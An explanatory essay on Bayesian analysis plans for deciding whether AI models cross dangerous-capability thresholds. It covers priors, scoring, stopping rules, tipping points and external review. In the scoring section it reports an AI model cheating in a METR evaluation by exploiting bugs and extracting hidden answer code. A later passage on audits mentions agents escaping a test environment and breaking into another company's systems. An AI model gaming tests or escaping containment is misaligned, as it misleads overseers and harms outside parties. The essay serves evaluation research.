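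In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) welcome the draft and reduce its demands to two rules: state the prior clearly, and let readers and reviewers assess its influence on the result. They acknowledge the concern that sponsors could choose an overly optimistic prior. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported comments from the drug industry trade group PhRMA that the documentation demands could discourage companies from using noninformative priors, which need less justification and checking. PhRMA asked for separate expectations for each type of prior. This objection is weaker for a small capability evaluation, where a supposedly noninformative prior on the spread can determine the result.

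Gelman and colleagues also want analysts to scrutinise both the prior and the statistical model once the data arrive, and to revise either if necessary. This is hard to reconcile with fixing everything in advance. An evaluator who had registered HalfNormal(0.1) and then saw a gap of 1.8 logits would be right to abandon that prior, but permission to revise also lets a developer abandon an inconvenient one. An analysis plan can allow justified revisions and guard against convenient ones by stating which prior predictive range counts as a conflict, which wider prior will then replace the original, and that the evaluators will report the result under the original prior either way.

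## What else the analysis plan has to settle

Some of the other entries in an analysis plan can change the result more than either the prior or the cut-off, even though they seem more routine.

### Tasks, runs and elicitation

The plan first has to define the estimand and list the tasks it covers. METR's 2024 example protocol for testing autonomous AI models sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to a month of work. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, sums the averages to get L, and converts L to a horizon of 4^L / 60 hours. Because every level has the same weight, adding more easy tasks does not raise the score.

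METR illustrated the formula with invented AI models. One passes 70% of day-long tasks and nothing longer, and its horizon is 8.2 hours. Another passes 40% of day-long, 30% of week-long and 20% of month-long tasks, but its horizon is only 2.8 hours because it fails more of the short ones. The second model is more dangerous if the worry is that a single long attack will succeed, but a 5-hour threshold would catch only the first. If the analysis plan leaves the estimand open, evaluators can pick whichever score falls below the threshold.

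The task list needs version numbers and a rule for excluding tasks. Evaluators do find broken tasks, and METR's protocol asks them to read the records of runs that did not get full marks, in case the task, the scoring or the tools caused the failure. But repairing or dropping tasks only after an unwelcome result biases the results towards the answer the evaluators want. One safeguard is to exclude a task only for reasons that someone could state without knowing whether the AI model passed.

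The entry for runs specifies how many runs the AI model makes at each task and which of them count. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses METR's run-level data, including 24,008 runs from the 228-task suite. Its results hold only if the scheduling of runs, the reruns and the exclusion of runs with fatal errors were unrelated to success or failure. Rerunning only the failures breaks this assumption. If an AI model has a 0.3 chance of passing a task and the evaluators repeat each failed run once, its apparent success probability becomes 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. Excluding crashes also inflates the success rate if runs that are going badly crash more often.

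Elicitation means bringing out an AI model's full ability through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and a sufficient budget. METR's protocol has evaluators tune these on development tasks and then score the AI model on separate test tasks, which avoids the overstated ability that tuning on the test tasks would produce. The protocol sets the computing budget for each task to at least twice the cost of the human labour the task would need. Stopping too early would understate ability, so evaluators ask whether another team could quickly and predictably do better on the test tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* series includes a structured protocol for elicitation experiments, dated July 2025.

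### Scoring, and what to do about cheating

The clearest case for fixing the scoring in advance is METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the AI model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public AI model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The 50% time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

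| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, a far wider range than Barry got from different curves. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it isn't a neutral option.

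The same thing can happen on a small suite. Suppose all eight passes at the eight-pass task turn out to be cheating. With a uniform prior, a threshold of 0.5 and no information from the other tasks, the three treatments give:

| Treatment | Passes counted | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0 of 10 | under 0.001 |
| Discarded | 0 of 2 | 0.125 |
| Successes | 8 of 10 | 0.967 |

At a cut-off of 0.1, the developer would add safeguards under two of the three treatments. In the middle row, the AI model has no honest passes, and the exceedance probability is above the cut-off only because two failures are too few to outweigh the prior.

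How to score runs in which the AI model cheats depends on the estimand. Counting them as failures suits an estimate of what the model achieves by permitted means, but can understate it, because an honest attempt might have succeeded. In a hacking evaluation, breaking into the scoring system is some evidence of hacking skill. A plan can specify one treatment for the main analysis, another for a required second analysis, and what happens if the two lead to different decisions.

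The plan also has to specify who checks for cheating and in which runs. The transcript check in METR's 2024 protocol covers runs that fell short of the maximum score, which finds ability that the score missed. Successful cheating produces passing runs, so someone has to read those too. METR says that cheating rates probably depend on prompts and the exact wording of tasks, which is another reason to freeze both before the first scored run.

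### Likelihood, stopping and failed fits

The likelihood gives the probability of the results for each possible success probability. Specifying it in the plan prevents evaluators from treating repeated runs as independent evidence. If one AI model makes one batch of runs at each task, a separate effect for each task already accounts for the correlation between those runs. If several AI models or settings share the tasks, the likelihood also needs a Beta layer.

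METR's 2024 protocol has a stopping rule for evaluators who want 95% confidence that an AI model is below a threshold. They first run every task once. If the 95% interval includes the threshold, they either repeat the whole suite until the interval lies below it, with a correction for early stopping, or treat the AI model as above the threshold. The rule puts the burden of proof on showing that the capability is absent. If the interval is read as a posterior interval, the posterior probability that the AI model is above the threshold must be less than about 0.025.

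An interval that accounts for having only six tasks may never fall below the threshold, however many times the evaluators repeat them. The plan therefore needs a maximum number of runs and a default decision if the evaluators reach it.

The computation used to fit a hierarchical model can also fail. Analysts usually run several Markov chains from different starting points and check that they reach the same answer. The standard check, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation inside each one. R-hat is close to 1 when the chains agree, and a common upper limit is 1.01. Without a limit set in advance, an analyst can accept a poor fit if its answer is convenient and rerun the model otherwise.

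The four-axis capabilities index on LessWrong shows why a limit alone is not enough. Its table of scores for AI models and groups of people is 6% full, and without extra assumptions, separate fits settled on different sets of skills. The developers then assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill, and that each release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last. After that, all ten fits agreed on the four skills, but four of the fits placed the human groups, and 18 older or smaller AI models, differently on agentic tasks.

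Both solutions fit the scores equally well. In the majority solution, the strongest AI models had probably passed the average person on abstract reasoning, and in the other they had not. The developers based their headline forecasts on the majority solution and openly reported the minority's forecasts in an appendix. Six of the ten fits reached the majority solution, but that does not give it a 60% probability, because the solution a chain reaches depends partly on where it starts.

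A threshold decision needs a rule for when the chains settle on different solutions. The evaluators could first rerun the fit with longer chains. If the chains still split, the evaluators could calculate the exceedance probability separately for each solution, report them all and act on the highest, since missing a crossed threshold is usually the worse error.

The evaluators choose a simpler fallback analysis in advance, such as a separate Beta posterior for each task, to use if the main analysis fails its checks. This prevents them from searching through alternatives when they can already see what each would conclude. They also log every deviation from the plan, with its date, the reason, whether anyone had seen results by then, and the result under the original plan if they can still calculate it.

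### A trial that fixed part of its analysis

The closest thing this field has to a full plan comes from a study of people using AI, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

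The pre-specified primary outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The researchers registered the trial before it began. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had AI help.

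They disclosed several changes. They replaced the planned test with an exact one because there were so few successes. After the study but before unblinding, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original value, because participants had received only small amounts of material. A fallback entry in the plan could have covered the change of test. The new pass mark belongs in a log of deviations, ideally alongside the result under the old mark.

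The plan should fix the estimand in advance because results can depend on which participants are counted. In the full group, which the plan had made primary, 68.8% of people assigned AI help succeeded at cell culture, against 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% and 62.5% succeeded (P = 0.025). A researcher free to choose between these groups afterwards could have reported either a significant benefit or a nonsignificant one.

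With so few completions, Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis after the fact. It pooled results across tasks and let participants differ in skill. It put the success rate on a typical task at 1.42 times as high with AI help, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They chose this statistical model from four by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores how well each one predicts a result from all the others. They made the comparison on the trial's own data. Scores closer to zero are better:

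| Statistical model | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Participants differ, tasks pooled (chosen) | −309.0 | 15.6 |
| Participants differ, tasks separate | −310.8 | 15.9 |
| Participants alike, tasks pooled | −362.7 | 15.9 |
| Participants alike, tasks separate | −364.9 | 16.3 |

The gap of about 54 points between the upper and lower pairs of models is good evidence that participants differ in skill. The gap of 1.8 between the top two is too small to settle whether to pool across tasks, so that choice was largely the researchers' own, and they made it after the results were in. The methods section describes the priors only as weakly informative. Hong and colleagues report that the pooled estimates were broadly consistent across all four statistical models, though the estimates for individual tasks differed.

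A pre-specified hierarchical analysis with the same statistical model and priors would have produced the same 1.42. But readers would know that nobody had chosen the analysis for its result, and the researchers would have had to think about the prior on the spread between tasks, which can barely be estimated from five tasks. The sample size might also have changed. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% on the core tasks. With the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Simulating the plan under a range of lower rates could have revealed that risk, and perhaps led them to make progress through the steps of each task the main outcome.

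A Bayesian plan would also have needed an effect threshold and a probability cut-off. Suppose the researchers had agreed to raise an alarm if AI help at least doubled success on a typical task. If the posterior is roughly log-normal, the published interval implies a probability of about 13% that the effect is that large. With a cut-off of 10%, the data reported as showing no significant difference would have triggered the alarm. The doubling threshold is invented, but the example shows how much the conclusion depends on choices missing from the original plan.

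### Checking the statistical model without choosing the answer

Bayesian statisticians normally revise a statistical model if its predictions disagree with the data, which conflicts with advance commitment in the same way as revising a prior. In the documentation for HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues describe the software as intended for analysts who have already explored their data and proposed candidate statistical models. If analysts did this with the results under test, they could not fix the analysis in advance.

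The documentation also points towards a way out, because it describes HiBayES as a tool for putting an evaluation plan into repeated use, with version control for data, code and results. Analysts can do their exploring on simulated data and on earlier AI models, freeze the analysis, and then apply it to the new one:

1. Simulate results from known success probabilities and confirm that the fitted model recovers them.
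2. Fit the candidates to the results of earlier AI models on the same tasks, and revise them as freely as usual.
3. Choose between them by predicting the results of AI models left out of the fit, since the real job will be to analyse one that nobody has seen.
4. Freeze the code, priors, checks and fallback in a dated record.
5. Run the frozen analysis once on the new AI model and report it, whatever the checks show.
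6. Label every later analysis as exploratory, and add the new results to the development data for the next plan.

The score used in step 3 needs to match the estimand. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a statistical model can do well on the full likelihood, which includes how much runs at the same task agree, while estimating success rates poorly. They also scored the estimated time horizon directly, which is what a plan needs to do if its threshold is on the horizon.

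Evaluators can still check the model after the freeze if they have already written down the checks and what follows from each result. For example, they can simulate many replicas of the results from the fitted model and count the tasks in each replica that come out all passes or all fails. If the real count is outside the range of 95% of the replicas, they switch to the fallback. The plan can also include cross-validation on the new data if it says which statistical model to use in a near tie like the one in the biology trial.

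The approach is weakest when a new AI model behaves unlike its predecessors. A plan developed on AI models that rarely cheated could have included a clear scoring rule and still have produced the time horizons that METR would not rely on for GPT-5.6 Sol. In dangerous domains, the earlier AI models may also have failed almost every task, so their results would provide little information about how much tasks differ.

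Developers who update the plan between releases may be tempted to favor changes that give the result they want. METR's 2024 protocol recommends that when an AI model reaches a threshold, the first response should often be to pause and build better evaluations. It warns that developers would then face pressure to build ones that give the result they want, and proposes scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public.

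### How threshold decisions have been made so far

There is no known public case of a developer or evaluator using a pre-specified hierarchical posterior to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. This is based on evaluators' summaries and secondary accounts of company documents, not a review of every system card (the safety report a developer publishes with an AI model), so it may have missed a case.

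The publicly explained decisions rest on judgement that combines several kinds of evidence. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol does not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it set aside its own time horizons and relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. The report's summary gives no probability that a threshold was exceeded.

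Anthropic's decisions appear to work similarly. Samadi's *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* describes how the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 moves from biological-risk evaluations to the Responsible Scaling Officer's determination of which safeguards are appropriate. According to a forecast by FutureSearch, Anthropic states in its share-offering filing of 10 November 2026 that it has met its threshold for AI research and development. The stated grounds are expected progress and overall acceleration, not the observed capabilities of current AI models. A posterior from a task suite could inform such a decision but could not determine it, because the estimand lies in the future.

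### A plan for the six tasks

The plan below covers one AI model and six hacking tasks, with a threshold of 0.5. The cut-off assumes that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the priors come from the expert's guesses described earlier. If the model passed the tasks 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 times, the exceedance probability would be a little under 0.9, and the developer would add safeguards. If all eight passes at the last task resulted from cheating, the probability in the main analysis would fall below the cut-off, but the second analysis would still require safeguards.

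| Entry | What the evaluators commit to before the first scored run |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The highest success probability among the six tasks, because an attacker can choose targets. The threshold is 0.5. |
| Tasks | The six listed tasks in their stored versions. A task leaves the list only if a reviewer who has not seen the results finds it unsolvable or broken. |
| Runs | Ten per task, in random order. The evaluators repeat a run only if the system failed before the AI model's first action. |
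| Elicitation | One prompt, one set of tools and one token budget, all tuned on separate development tasks. |
| Scoring | Automated tests decide each run. Two people read every pass for cheating. Cheating, refusals and timeouts count as failures. A second analysis counts cheating as success, and the developer acts if either analysis passes the cut-off. |
| Likelihood | passes_j ~ Binomial(10, p_j), logit(p_j) = θ_j, θ_j ~ Normal(m, τ) |
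| Priors | m ~ Normal(−1.4, 0.9), τ ~ HalfNormal(2.7) |
| Decision rule | Add safeguards if the exceedance probability is above 0.1. |
| Stopping | Nobody analyses the results before all sixty runs are complete, and there are no extra runs. |
| Checks | Four chains, with R-hat below 1.01 for every quantity. The highest and lowest pass counts lie within the range of 95% of simulated replicas. |
| Fallback | If the chains disagree, rerun once with longer chains, then act on the solution with the highest exceedance probability. If the replicas do not match, analyse each task alone with a uniform prior and act if any task passes the cut-off. Three passes at one task are then enough. |
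| Deviations | A public log gives the date, the reason, who had seen results, and the outcome under the original plan. |

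## How outside reviewers can contest the prior

Evaluators publish a prior before testing so that nobody can pick a convenient one afterwards. The case for letting outsiders contest it has three premises:

1. The developer has an interest in a low estimate of its AI model's ability, because a high one brings costly safeguards or delay.
2. A prior can produce a low estimate.
3. Outsiders can challenge a prior that the developer publishes in advance.

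The first premise is plausible but not always true. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI audits, cites research on other industries to support the claim that audited companies have strong incentives to game the process. But high scores also help sell products, so some developers will be happy to announce a powerful model.

A prior set in good faith can also be biased. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) describes a trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancers. Ten specialists interviewed before any results were out expected, on average, that neutrons would do slightly better than standard radiotherapy. After 59 deaths, the death rate with standard treatment was about two thirds of the rate with neutrons, and earlier trials had also favored standard treatment. *Bayesian methods in health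 technology assessment* (Spiegelhalter, Myles and colleagues, 2000) concludes that subjective priors tend to show predictable biases, and that nobody should take a prior seriously unless its author states the evidence for it.

The second premise holds for small suites, where the choice of κ alone reversed the decision on the eight-pass task. The prior matters much less with thirty tasks. Choices other than the prior can also lower an estimate, as METR's scoring of cheating runs showed.

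The third premise is the weakest, because people can publish a prior without anyone reading it closely. Luettgau and colleagues printed the priors for HiBayES in full. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) then described them as non-informative, although the HalfNormal(0.1) prior on the spread between domains is so narrow that the results contradict it. A useful challenge requires someone who works out what the prior implies and a developer who has to respond.

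### Measurement or negotiation

Critics can object that a contested prior turns a measurement into a negotiation. This is close to literally true in medicine. Berry Consultants, which designs Bayesian trials, says that it and federal regulators agree on informative priors in advance, and that two investigators with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same data. The developers of evalstats, the frequentist package, give the difficulty of constructing priors and the expectations of some users among their reasons for not using Bayesian methods.

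The usual reply is that every analysis contains such choices and most of them are unstated. For the six tasks, an analyst who reports the eight-pass task's own pass rate has in effect set κ to 0, and one who reports only the overall pass rate has set it to infinity. Neither has written down a prior, but the first concludes that the AI model is very probably above 0.5 on that task and the second that it is far below. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, an ICML 2026 paper, similarly argues that claims about an AI model's abilities depend on prior beliefs, task demands and other factors that affect performance, and that a Bayesian framework makes these dependencies explicit.

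The reply is right about κ, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Conventional methods limit an analyst's freedom because everyone uses the same ones, whereas an analyst can set a prior anywhere on a continuous scale. Two restrictions help. The negotiation ends before the first scored run, so neither side knows which prior will favour it. The evaluators also report pass counts in a results section and put everything that depends on a prior in a separate section on interpretation, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend for trials.

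### A set of priors agreed beforehand

Reviewers and developers do not have to agree on one prior. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar take the idea of a community of priors, which covers the views of a range of reasonable people, from Kass and Greenhouse (1989). Their set includes a reference prior that adds as little information as possible, a clinical prior based on expert opinion or earlier studies, and sceptical and enthusiastic priors that mark the ends of the range.

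The sceptical and enthusiastic priors are both set by formula. The sceptical prior is centred on no treatment effect and gives a 5% chance to an effect larger than the one the trial was designed to detect. The enthusiastic prior is centred on that effect and gives a 5% chance to no benefit at all. For a typical trial design, each prior carries about as much information as a quarter of the planned patients would. The trial's monitors test good early results against the sceptical prior and poor ones against the enthusiastic prior, so the results have to be strong enough to convince someone inclined to doubt them.

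One of their examples is a trial that added the drug misonidazole to radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. The drug damaged nerves, so clinicians wanted it to raise two-year control of the tumour from 25% to 40% before they would accept it. At the third interim analysis, the probability of a benefit that large was 0.4% under the reference prior, 0.1% under the sceptical one and 1.6% under the enthusiastic one. The organisers had stopped the trial without using Bayesian methods, but the reanalysis shows that even an enthusiast would have had little reason to continue.

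A capability evaluation can use the same construction. With a threshold of 0.5, the sceptical prior can be Beta(2.5, 7.5), the group distribution from the six-task example at κ = 10, which gives a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The alarmed prior can be its mirror image, Beta(7.5, 2.5), which gives a 5% chance of being below the threshold. If the AI model passes eight of ten runs, the exceedance probability is above 0.1 under both priors. If it fails all ten, the probability is almost zero under the sceptical prior but 0.12 under the alarmed one. Under the alarmed prior, the developer would therefore have to add safeguards whatever the test result.

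The problem is that the alarmed prior weighs as much as the whole test. With forty runs it would weigh a quarter as much, as in the trials, and the AI model could be cleared by passing about a third of them or fewer. The opposite problem arises at κ = 50 with a group mean of 0.25, where even ten passes in ten runs give an exceedance probability below 0.03. A sensible rule is therefore to admit a prior to the set only if the planned runs could lead to either decision under it.

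### Finding the tipping point

Reviewers can also work backwards from the decision. In a tipping-point analysis, they look for the prior at which the decision changes and then consider whether anyone could defend it. For the eight-pass task, the posterior is Beta(0.25κ + 8, 0.75κ + 2), and the exceedance probability falls as κ rises:

| κ | 10 | 20 | 27 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

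With a cut-off of 0.1, the decision changes near κ = 27. Reviewers who think κ is 5 and reviewers who think it is 15 don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would add safeguards. The remaining dispute is whether the tasks are as alike as κ = 27 implies, with a standard deviation between tasks of about 8 percentage points and 95% of success probabilities between roughly 0.11 and 0.43.

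If the tasks were as alike as κ = 27 implies, at least one of six would pass eight or more runs in only about one suite in 70. The six results are about nine times as probable at the best-fitting κ as at 27. The developer could fairly answer that the other five tasks look quite similar and that the evidence against similarity rests on a single task. But that task is the one that caused the concern, and the developer would need a reason, given before the test, to expect a hacking task like it to behave like the rest.

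The tipping point depends on the group mean and the cut-off. With the group mean fixed at 0.14, the pass rate of the other five tasks, the decision flips near κ = 17 instead. The standard deviation between tasks at the tipping point is again about 8 points, so it is a more stable quantity to debate than κ. If a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off rises to 0.25 and the decision flips near κ = 19.

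Few analysts would fix κ at one value, so reviewers can also look for a tipping point in the prior weights. If the developer's prior puts some weight on κ = 50 and splits the rest evenly between 2 and 10, the exceedance probability after updating on the six results is below 0.1 only if the prior weight on κ = 50 was at least about 99%. A developer who published such a prior would be claiming near certainty that the tasks are alike, which is easy to challenge.

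### Bounds over a whole class of priors

A tipping point describes one dimension of the prior at a time, but a hierarchical model has several priors, and a combination of modest changes can flip a decision that none of them would flip alone. To address this, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use imprecise probability, which replaces the single prior with a class of priors and reports the lowest and highest posterior probabilities that result.

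Their statistical model uses the same Beta group distribution as the six-task example, with a mean μ and a concentration they call ν. The mean has a Beta(a, b) prior and the concentration has a Gamma(c, d) prior. The assessor gives a range for each of a, b, c and d, and the software fits the statistical model for many combinations of values within those ranges. They applied this method to four AI models on the same coding and reasoning benchmarks that Luettgau and colleagues used.

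If the lowest exceedance probability in the class is above the cut-off, the developer adds safeguards. If the highest is below the cut-off, the AI model is cleared. In both cases every prior in the class leads to the same decision, so nobody whose prior is in the class can object. If the cut-off lies between the two bounds, the decision depends on which prior is used. In the six-task example, a class with κ from 2 to 20 gives bounds of 0.23 and 0.94, both above the cut-off, so the developer adds safeguards. Extending the class to κ = 50 moves the lower bound to under 0.01, which is below the cut-off, so the decision then depends on the prior.

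Reviewers need to check which priors a class of priors contains. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate a belief that reliability is between 0.8 and 0.9 into Beta priors with a from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. The prior mean is a/(a + b), so a = 8 and b = 4 give 0.67, well below the stated range. In their simpler example, a coin lands heads three times in ten, and both parameters of its Beta prior range from 1 to 3. They report bounds of 0.31 and 0.38 for the posterior mean, but their formula gives 4/14 and 6/14, or 0.29 and 0.43. Their main experiments sample 160 parameter combinations per domain, which may miss the extremes and make the bounds too narrow.

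The method also assumes that each task starts afresh and that results are independent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude agentic work in which tasks affect one another through memory or tools. Hacking evaluations that reset the environment before every run could meet the first assumption, but most published results on agents suggest they would still need a Beta layer.

### A review in steps

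No AI developer is known to have run a review of this kind. The procedure below combines practice in clinical trials with current proposals for auditing AI:

1. The developer publishes the analysis plan, with the exact prior, the evidence behind it and the range of results it predicts. Details of dangerous tasks go to reviewers in confidence.
2. Reviewers have a fixed period, such as four weeks, to comment. An objection counts if it proposes a specific alternative prior, gives evidence for it, and leaves both decisions possible with the planned runs.
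3. The developer answers each objection in writing, and the objections and answers go on the public record.
4. An independent person decides which alternatives meet the conditions, and these join the developer's prior in the agreed set.
5. The evaluators freeze the set, run the tests, and report the decision under every prior in it, with the tipping point.
6. If the decisions differ, the developer follows the rule for disagreement that the plan laid down.
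7. Reviewers repeat the analysis from the run-level results and publish what they find. Their findings feed into the next plan.

The time limit in step 2 keeps a critic from delaying a test indefinitely. The conditions on objections stop a critic from forcing safeguards by proposing an extreme prior.

Acting on the most cautious admissible prior is the simplest rule for disagreement, and it removes the developer's incentive to dig in. It also produces false alarms. To see how many, suppose that the developer adds safeguards if any of the six tasks has an exceedance probability above 0.1 at a threshold of 0.5. The agreed set has three priors: tasks fairly alike (κ = 10), tasks varied (κ = 2), and each task analysed alone with a uniform prior. The group mean is fixed at 0.25 for the first two. Binomial calculations give:

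| Prior | Passes in ten runs that trigger action | False alarms, all six tasks at 0.1 | False alarms, all six tasks at 0.2 | Misses, one task at 0.6 and five at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 10 | 5 | 1% | 18% | 16% |
| κ = 2 | 4 | 7% | 54% | 5% |
| Each task alone | 3 | 35% | 90% | 1% |

The cautious rule always follows the last row. It nearly eliminates misses, but if every task has a true success probability of 0.2, it leads the developer to add unnecessary safeguards nine times in ten. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as assumed earlier, and the ordinary tasks have a success probability of 0.1, the cautious rule has a lower expected loss than using κ = 10 only if there was at least about a 20% chance beforehand that one task was as dangerous as the last column assumes. Like an alarmed prior, the rule can count the harm of a miss twice.

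When the priors disagree, adding runs is often better than going straight to the cautious rule. With fifty runs per task, the number of passes that triggers action is 23 under κ = 10 and 21 under the other two priors. If the tasks' true pass rate is 0.2, the cautious rule's false alarm rate also falls from 90% to below 1%. The plan could therefore require extra runs when the priors disagree and use the cautious rule only if they still disagree afterward. Extra runs help with questions about the tested tasks, but a dispute about untested tasks calls for more tasks.

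### What reviewers need, and what auditors would get

To repeat a hierarchical analysis, reviewers need the run-level results, a list of task families and the code. The run-level results, including excluded and repeated runs, let them change the prior, the scoring or the likelihood. The list of task families lets them test the judgement that the tasks are exchangeable. The code shows what the analysis did, which may differ from its description. METR's analysis, for example, included an unintended penalty on the slope. Outsiders also could not fully trace the disagreement between the two Bayesian reanalyses of METR's data because code was missing.

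This request is modest because every calculation about the six tasks uses only the pass counts 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8, which don't reveal how to carry out an attack. An overall score of 15 passes in 60 runs would not be enough, because it doesn't show how much the results vary between tasks.

Evaluation reports rarely provide this kind of context. Staufer, Yang and colleagues gave 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 scores from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly they described each part of the process. The average was 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for the auditors' access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how auditors were selected and paid. Review and communication averaged 1.10, but a report could earn full marks by stating that no review took place.

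Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed auditing proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous checks that could rule out serious deception by the company, and consider the two highest infeasible at present. Auditors would get secure access to non-public information such as model internals, training processes and governance records. They could define their own metrics instead of just validating the company's, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The power to define metrics would naturally include choosing the prior, and giving auditors run-level results would disclose less than giving them model internals.

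Recent practice is more restrictive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the external investigation after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main AI model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

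Goyal and colleagues also tested how different resources help auditors. More data and computing power helped more than deeper access to the classifier in estimating how differently it treats two groups. But access to its inner layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported the classifier's real responses. The experiments used small classifiers rather than frontier AI models, so the comparison with capability evaluations is loose. Still, they suggest that run-level data may be enough to contest a prior, and that outsiders who worry about altered results also need access to the AI model, for example to rerun some of the tasks.

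### Declaring and justifying assumptions

A prior is one of the assumptions behind an evaluation. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulation should require developers to list and justify such assumptions, publicly where this is safe, and that third-party experts should review the justifications. The assumptions it lists include that the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, that an AI model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have brought out the AI model's full ability. The paper argues that development should stop if the justification is inadequate.

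Barnett and Thiergart do not discuss priors, but the prior could be added to the assumptions they want justified. It would be one of the easier ones to justify, because test results can contradict a claim about how alike the tasks are. Test results cannot show that evaluators have thought of every threat, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently justify that assumption for AI systems acting autonomously. Applied strictly today, their default for unjustified assumptions would halt the development of any high-risk system whose safety case depends on them, which is much harsher than acting on the most cautious prior. Reviewers can contest the prior now, but it is a smaller part of the safety case, and accepting it does not mean accepting the tasks.

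### Letting affected groups take part

So far the reviewers have been experts. Long (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics Facilitates Stakeholder Participation in Evaluation of Generative AI*, argues that Bayesian methods can also give a voice to the people whom AI systems affect. (This argument is from the first version, of April 2025; the paper now has a different title.) Long regards affected communities, especially minoritised ones, as experts through their own experience. Evaluators would turn their expectations into a prior, mostly by asking about observable outputs, because nobody can interpret the system's internal parameters. The posterior from one round of testing would become the prior for the next.

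The idea has a precedent in medicine, where Spiegelhalter's *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas Into Health Care Evaluation* combines a community of priors with explicit recognition of the many stakeholders in an evaluation. Long acknowledges that evaluators may need strong assumptions to connect a black-box system's outputs to the prior, and that the approach takes more queries than ordinary benchmarking. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a study with three communities, discusses the tension between participation and scale.

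Combining people's answers is also difficult. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar asked nine clinicians how much a new radiotherapy schedule would improve survival, and two of the answers did not overlap. The researchers averaged the nine distributions. Multiplying them together (a geometric mean) would have failed because every outcome had a probability of zero from at least one clinician. In a capability evaluation, multiplication would also let one confident expert rule out a danger that everyone else considered possible, so averaging is safer.

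Another objection is that a prior's influence fades as data accumulate, so a community's contribution would shrink with every additional task. Long's example is an evaluation of bias, where affected people know well what counts as harm. They are less likely to know how often an AI model can break into a server. For dangerous capabilities, their knowledge is more useful for choosing tasks and judging how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Staff at a hospital that has been through a cyberattack can say a good deal about that comparison, and extra runs do not reduce the influence of their judgment.
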